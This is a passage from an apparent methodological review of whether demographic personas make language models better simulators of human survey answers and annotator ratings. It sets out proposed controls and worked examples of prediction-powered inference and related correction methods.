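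The table shows the average distance between the estimated and actual distributions. A distance of 0.15 means that 15% of the answers would have to move to another option for the two to match.

| Survey | No context | Country | One attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, wave 26 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, wave 29 | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
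| SocSci210, MP3DR | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| SocSci210, NJ5DX | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Average | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.197 |

Naming one demographic attribute improved the estimates in four of the five surveys compared with an empty prompt, but naming only the country worked almost as well on average. Compared with the country prompt, naming the attribute improved the estimates in two surveys, worsened them in two and made no difference in one. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model that the respondents are American. Comparing personas only with an empty prompt would mistakenly attribute that benefit to the demographic details.

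Longer descriptions didn't help either. When Claude wrote a varied set of 30 personas for each group, the average distance was 0.206, and the estimates were worse than with a single attribute in four of the five surveys. Lee and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so differences of about 0.01 in a single survey may be noise. In a pilot study, they found little improvement beyond 30 personas.

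Because the replies were percentages for a whole group, they provide little evidence about persona votes.

### Literary roles and simulated experts

In the story-similarity test by Upravitelev and colleagues, the majority vote of the 31 roles was more accurate than the average single role. This gain may not come from the personas, because a vote among repeated calls without a persona would also have removed random error, and they report no such vote.

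Upravitelev and colleagues had each persona judge every item ten times at a temperature of 1, and the answers contained plenty of random error for voting to remove. On average, a persona's answers matched its own most common answer 83% of the time with Qwen3, 92% with Gemma 3 and 72% with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Gemma 3 had the least noise and gained the least from voting.

The personas themselves did contribute some differences. After the researchers reduced each persona's ten answers to the most common one, Krippendorff's alpha among the 31 personas was 0.73 with Qwen3, 0.72 with Gemma 3 and 0.49 with gpt-oss-20b. The noise left after a vote of ten is probably too small to account for all of this disagreement. It is unknown whether these differences made the majority vote more accurate, which could be tested by comparing it with a vote of 31 calls without a persona on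 the same items.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without personas, though in debates instead of votes. Two education experts had labelled 825 remarks by mathematics tutors, using 29 types of teaching move and a "none" category. They disagreed on 336 and later settled on a consensus label for each. For each of these remarks, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4o debate for up to ten rounds, with each copy starting from one expert's original label. In one condition, each copy also received a persona drawn from that expert's PhD thesis.

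The debates reached the experts' consensus label in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the experts' two labels, if the consensus was always one of them. The gap between the conditions is 15 debates, and chance would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time if the outcomes were independent. Both conditions used the same remarks, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but He and colleagues don't report one. The result is no evidence that personas helped and only weak evidence that they did harm.

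The simulated experts also disagreed too rarely. When GPT-4o labelled all 825 remarks from scratch, once with each expert's persona, the two sets of labels differed on 110 remarks (13%), compared with 41% for the real experts. The two personas' labels matched the consensus 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. Debate produced the right label for only 21.8% of the 110 disputed remarks, and the combined accuracy was 41.3%, no better than the more accurate persona alone.

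He and colleagues then had four models label the same remarks with each expert's persona and with none. Cohen's kappa between any two of these three conditions ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 within a model, but only from about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona. Removing or exchanging the persona changed the labels less than switching to another model. The researchers dropped the personas for their main experiment and used disagreement among six models from different companies to find difficult remarks for the experts to review.

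## Controls and methods that add information

Personas can seem to improve labels for reasons unrelated to demographics, such as voting or the extra text in the prompt. Researchers can test these explanations with controls, most of which require only extra model calls.

### Five controls

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No persona, same number of calls | Voting alone improved the labels |
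| Irrelevant attributes, such as a favourite planet | Any extra text would have changed the labels as much |
| Repeated calls with each persona | The personas' answers differ only by chance |
| Shuffled profiles | Any realistic profile would work as well as the right one |
| The overall average for every group | The model predicts what people in general think, but not how groups differ |

The prompt without a persona should differ from the persona prompt only in the attributes. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), one prompt tells the model to take part in a psychology experiment as a human participant, and the other adds an age, gender and education level to the same instructions. Kumagae and Kaneko also kept the number of calls equal by generating 100 respondents for each combination of attributes, from no attributes to eight. They varied the wording at random among respondents, so a single phrasing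 can't explain a difference between conditions.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested how irrelevant attributes affect a model's ratings. They took the idea from Mukherjee and colleagues, who had used details such as a favourite planet or a house number. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the comments and emails that Pei and Jurgens had collected. Some prompts listed a real annotator's demographics, and others listed a random height, zodiac sign, house number, pastime and favourite colour. Demographics moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, and the irrelevant details sometimes moved them more than demographics did.

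These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random error alone can produce them. Suppose a model rates a comment 2 in 90% of calls and 3 in the other 10%. Two calls with the same prompt will then differ by one point 18% of the time, for an average change of 0.18. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they couldn't subtract this noise, which they could have measured by repeating calls with each prompt.

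The case for demographics here depends on differences between attribute values. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 points for non-binary personas, 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women, while no zodiac sign or house number stood out. This is some evidence that the model responds to what the attributes mean, though only 124 ratings came from non-binary annotators. The result doesn't show that the model's ratings moved closer to those annotators' own.

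At the other extreme, personas may change nothing. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports 982 answers to a moral dilemma about whether to push a man in front of a train to save five people. The prompts contained 384 combinations of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education, yet every answer gave the same verdict.

Shuffling profiles tests whether it matters which annotator gets which persona. If each prompt contains only a persona and a comment, this control requires no new model calls. The researcher can compare the Black personas' answers with Asian annotators' ratings, for example. If the answers fit Black and Asian annotators' ratings equally well, the personas carry no information about the difference between the groups. But shuffling can't test a modal vote, because reassigning the votes to different annotators doesn't change the pooled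 result. Testing a modal vote requires personas with irrelevant attributes or prompts without a persona.

The last control tests whether personas predict ratings better than a guess that ignores groups. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had four models predict individual annotators' ratings from demographic personas and compared the predictions with a baseline that gave every text the dataset's mean rating. The table shows the average error in rating points.

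| Dataset | Mean rating for every text | Best of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Doctor-patient communication | 0.873 | 0.989 |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 |
| Chatbot safety (three-point scale) | 0.829 | 0.488 |

On two of the five datasets, all four models did worse than a baseline that gives rude and polite emails the same rating. Their lead over the baseline on offensiveness is also doubtful. In a sample of 1,000 ratings from the same dataset, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* reports averages of 1.77 for men and 1.58 for women. Always answering 1 would be off by an average of only 0.77 points for men and 0.58 for women. A stricter baseline would predict each comment's average rating across all annotators.

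### An audit of whose profile matters

*Necessary for What?*, an audit from November 2026, varied whose profile the model received and how many fields the profile contained. It used a Pew survey on economic inequality (1,000 people, 63 questions) and an international survey on national identity (1,513 Americans, 27 questions). Eleven open-weight models predicted each person's answer to a question, given a profile and eight of that person's other answers. The profile could be the person's own record, another participant's, a census record, an invented persona, or only the country. The researchers read the models' probabilities for every option, so the predictions involved no random sampling.

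To judge group comparisons, they selected 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew survey that were at least 5 percentage points and statistically clear. They then counted how many of these the models reproduced in the right direction and by the same standard. For comparison, they fitted a regression to other participants' answers to the same question, using the same inputs. The table shows the Pew results, with the median for the eleven models.

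| Profile | Change in error for the whole sample (points) | Group differences reproduced, models | Group differences reproduced, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | – | 22.6% | 41.8% |
| Own record, 15 fields | −0.74 | 41.8% | 82.2% |
| Own record, 10 fields | −1.07 | 40.0% | 72.8% |
| Own record, 7 fields | −0.43 | 34.5% | 68.1% |
| Own record, 4 fields | −0.75 | 31.3% | 65.8% |
| Another participant's, 10 fields | −0.38 | 10.7% | 40.0% |
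| Census record, 10 fields | −0.81 | 12.9% | 40.3% |
| Invented persona, 4 fields | −0.77 | 18.0% | 40.4% |
| Invented persona, 9 fields | +0.53 | 15.5% | 39.9% |

Without a profile, the models' whole-sample estimates were off by 22 to 51 points across the two surveys, so the improvement of less than a point from adding one hardly matters. A census record improved the estimates about as much as the person's own record. However, the person's own record nearly doubled the share of group differences that the models reproduced, while a stranger's record lowered that share below its level with no profile. Removing fields mostly harmed comparisons between groups defined by those fields. When the researchers dropped religion, for example, the share of reproduced differences between religious groups fell from 23% to 13%.

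Seven models also made predictions without the earlier answers, which is closer to an ordinary persona call. On the Pew questions, adding the person's own record improved the estimate for the whole sample by 10.2 points, and so did adding a shuffled record. The two gains match almost entirely because of the design, since shuffling only changes which person each prediction belongs to. The comparison between groups is more informative. Own records reproduced 40% of the differences between groups, while shuffled records reproduced about 1%.

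The researchers then regrouped the predictions from shuffled records by the profile in the prompt. In the survey, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks outside a retirement account. In the median model, the predicted gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in their prompts and 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income. The eight real answers in the prompt had little effect, even though they came from the person being simulated. Relying on the profile is fine for estimating a group's average if the model gets the profile's effect right. But a panel simulated this way can pass a check on known group differences without representing its individual members.

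The models often got the effect of the label wrong. The median simulated difference was about a fifth of the real one, and about one in nine of the models' clear differences pointed the wrong way. For instance, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say the government isn't responsible for providing retirement income, but seven of the eleven models put atheists higher. The median model reproduced 76% of differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, and 22% of differences in attitudes, compared with 92% and 77% for the regression. Judging a comment is more like stating an attitude, so the median model's figure for attitudes is probably the better guide for annotation.

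Larger models did better, and the best reproduced about 60% of the Pew differences. Drawing one answer per person can widen small gaps, so this audit's use of probabilities may also help explain why it found compressed differences where Smith found exaggerated ones.

### A small study with all five controls

The study needs items that many people from known groups have rated. Suitable data already exist. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 104 people had all rated for safety. A researcher could take 200 of them and proceed as follows:

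1. Split the raters in each group at random into two halves. One half supplies the labels to predict, and the other supplies the overall average for each item.
2. Write 12 personas that match the raters' groups, and call the model four times for each persona and item (9,600 calls).
3. Do the same with 12 irrelevant profiles of similar length and format (9,600 calls).
4. Make 48 calls per item with the same instructions and no profile (9,600 calls).
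5. Compare the conditions item by item, treating the 200 items as the sample instead of the 28,800 calls.

| Comparison | Counts for personas | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Personas and no persona | The modal label is right on more items | It is right on no more items |
| Personas and irrelevant profiles | Demographic profiles fit people better | Both fit equally well |
| Between and within personas | Personas differ by more than repeated calls explain | Noise explains the differences |
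| Right and wrong group | Each persona fits its own group best | It fits other groups as well |
| Personas and overall average | Personas predict the group's ratings better | The overall average is at least as good |

The researcher should choose the target before looking at the results. If the target is a single label per item, the first two comparisons are enough to judge the personas, which could pass both without representing any group. If the target is group averages or distributions, the personas should pass the last four comparisons.

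A study of this size can detect only fairly large effects on the modal label. If the votes with and without personas differ in correctness on 20 of the 200 items, a 15 to 5 split in favour of personas would be statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a 14 to 6 split would not (p = 0.12). Personas would therefore have to improve accuracy by about five percentage points for the difference to be significant.

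If personas differ reliably but each fits other groups as well as its own, the model is responding to the demographic attributes in ways that don't match the differences between human groups. If each persona fits its own group best but predicts that group's labels less accurately than the overall average does, the cause may be an offset shared by all the personas, which a modest number of human labels can correct.

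### Correcting an average with human labels

Asking a model for a group's average or mixing model families can reduce error, but neither measures the error that remains. Prediction-powered inference does, by comparing the model with people on a small random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Average the model's labels over the whole dataset.
2. Have people label a random sample, and find the model's mean error on it.
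3. Subtract that error from the average in the first step.

corrected average = model's average on all items − (model's average on the sample − people's average on the sample)

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 comments women find offensive. The model labels 34% of the comments offensive. The researcher draws 200 comments at random and has one randomly chosen woman label each. The women label 54 of the 200 offensive (27%), and the model labels 70 offensive (35%). The model's rate on this sample is 8 points higher than the women's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 comments is 34 − 8 = 26%.

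The precision depends on how often the model and the women disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 200 comments, and the model labels 18 of these offensive while the women label the other 2 offensive. The error is then +1 on 18 comments, −1 on 2 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.1 − 0.08² = 0.094. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.094/200), or 4.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 27% with a margin of 6.2 points, and the researcher would need about 220 more human labels to reduce that margin to 4.2 points without the model.

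A less accurate model reduces the margin less. If the two disagreed on 40 comments, 28 one way and 12 the other, the mean error would still be 8 points, but the margin would be 6.1 points, almost the same as without the model. A later version of the method weights the model's labels to minimize the margin. Here, a weight of about one half would reduce it to 5.2 points.

The method removes shared error from the group's average even if the model is inaccurate, but the sample must be random and the annotators must come from the population of interest. A researcher can also apply it to each label's share to estimate the group's label distribution, but it doesn't correct the label of any single comment. Personas are useful here only if they bring the model's labels closer to the group's, which would reduce the margin of error.

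### Directing human labels to the hardest groups

A random sample may include very few people from a small group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* estimates an average for each group and directs more of the human labelling to groups where the language model errs most. It starts with a random batch of human labels and trains a second model to predict the language model's squared error from an annotator's demographics. Annotators with a high predicted error are more likely to be in the next batch, and the predictions are updated after each batch. To keep the estimates unbiased, each human correction is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a label with a 40% chance counts half as much as one with a 20% chance.

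The researchers tested this on 1,000 ratings each of offensiveness and politeness, with a budget of 200 human labels, and repeated the test 20 times. The table gives GPT-5.2's results for offensiveness. Coverage is how often the confidence interval contained the group's true average.

| Method | Error, average of three age groups (points) | Coverage | Error, age 50 and over (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
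| No persona | 20.1 | 12% | 27.9 |
| Persona | 19.7 | 13% | 28.4 |
| A few labelled examples in the prompt | 14.2 | 53% | 24.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 3.9 | 95% | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, directed sample | 6.0 | 95% | 5.2 |

Personas barely changed the error, while 200 human labels removed most of it. But the comparison doesn't include an estimate from those 200 labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the model's labels contributed.

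Directing the labels improved the estimate for older annotators by only 0.4 points and made the average across age groups worse. The error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, although they lost only two of their 87 labels, out of 200 in total. The unequal weights, which make an average noisier, may therefore have increased the error more than the loss of labels.

For politeness, the error for people aged 50 and over was 13.6 points with the random sample and 11.2 with the directed one. GPT-5.2 without a persona had an error of 11.5 points for this group, so correcting with a random sample did not help. The random sample included only nine labels from older annotators on average, and the directed sample included twelve. The researchers present the method as a way to improve estimates for particular groups, but in their simulations it beat random sampling only when people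 labelled at least 20% of the data. For a known small group, setting a minimum number of annotators in advance would be simpler.

### Learning individual annotators' habits

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether training could help researchers predict what a particular person would say, which correcting averages doesn't do. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a base model, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained it to predict each annotator's label from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identification number; or all of these.

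For new texts from annotators in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators outside the training data, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone. If the model had learned how groups label, demographics should also have improved its predictions for new members of those groups.

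In a further test, demographics helped with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, but gave no consistent gain for those who shared a common profile. A description such as "a Black man aged 60 to 69 with a college degree" may fit just one annotator, so the model can use it to identify that person. Researchers who test a persona model on the people it was trained on can therefore wrongly conclude that it has learned how groups annotate when it has memorized individuals.

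This approach improves predictions of individual judgements and of the distribution of labels for a text. The predicted distributions improve most where annotators disagree. The approach requires past labels from every annotator it simulates, about 30 to 35 each in four of the datasets and 244 in the safety data. All the annotators were in the United States, and the distributions represent a wider group only if these annotators do.

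### Describing values instead of demographics

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, extend predictions to new annotators. One model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. They fine-tune a second model, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the annotators to predict ratings from these descriptions, then test it on the other half. Unlike the hidden attitudes that Bang and colleagues drew at random, each profile comes from a real person's answers.

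Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each kind of description improves the predictions:

usable information = average of log P(actual rating | text, description) − average of log P(actual rating | text)

Suppose a model gives a person's actual rating a probability of 50% from the text alone, 64% with the person's past ratings and 60% with the value profile. The past ratings then add log(0.64/0.50) = 0.25 and the profile adds log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18, so the profile keeps 74% of the information that the past ratings add.

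In the four large datasets, value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings. In one of these datasets, the "annotators" are written moral values instead of people. Demographics added little, except in a political opinion survey, where they included party affiliation and predicted answers better than the value profiles did. Using both generally worked best.

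A few profiles can sometimes replace a separate profile for each person. On chatbot safety, sorting annotators into two profiles kept 60% of the usable information. One profile described tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other sensitivity to potential harm. When Sorensen and colleagues used four profiles, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups, so personas based on age, race or gender would have missed the main division. For hate speech, clustering kept much less of the information, but still at least 20%.

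Value profiles mainly improve predictions of individual judgements, and they require at least a few past ratings from each person and a larger labelled dataset for training. They were less successful at simulating a whole population. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles to predict how often two annotators would agree on each text, but the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because each text had only about five human ratings.

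### Combining synthetic and human labels

Xu and colleagues used persona labels as extra training data, not as a substitute for people. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a network with several specialized parts. It receives the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's demographics, and a gate selects two or three experts to predict the rating. This design is meant to let people from similar groups share an expert without fitting everyone to a single pattern.

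Trained on human labels alone, DEM-MoE had the lowest error in every demographic group on toxicity. It also did well on offensiveness and doctor-patient communication, but a fine-tuned Llama model beat it on safety. In four of the datasets, 85% to 92% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so some of its success on those datasets may come from recognizing individual annotators, as in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. The overlap was only 40% on toxicity, its best dataset.

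Xu and colleagues then added ratings from persona-prompted models. They tried training on the synthetic ratings first and then the human ones, mixing the two equally, and giving more weight to synthetic ratings from rarer groups and from personas that had matched people better. Mixing in synthetic ratings reduced the error in predicting individual ratings of offensiveness and safety. It had no clear benefit for politeness or for doctor-patient communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience.

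The gains could have come from the model's general judgement of each text rather than from demographic information in the personas. All the synthetic ratings came from persona prompts, and ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas selected to cover different kinds of annotators. Adding the same number of ratings generated without a persona would test this explanation. The method also needs a large human dataset, from about 7,500 ratings for doctor-patient communication to 538,100 for toxicity, with demographics recorded for each annotator.
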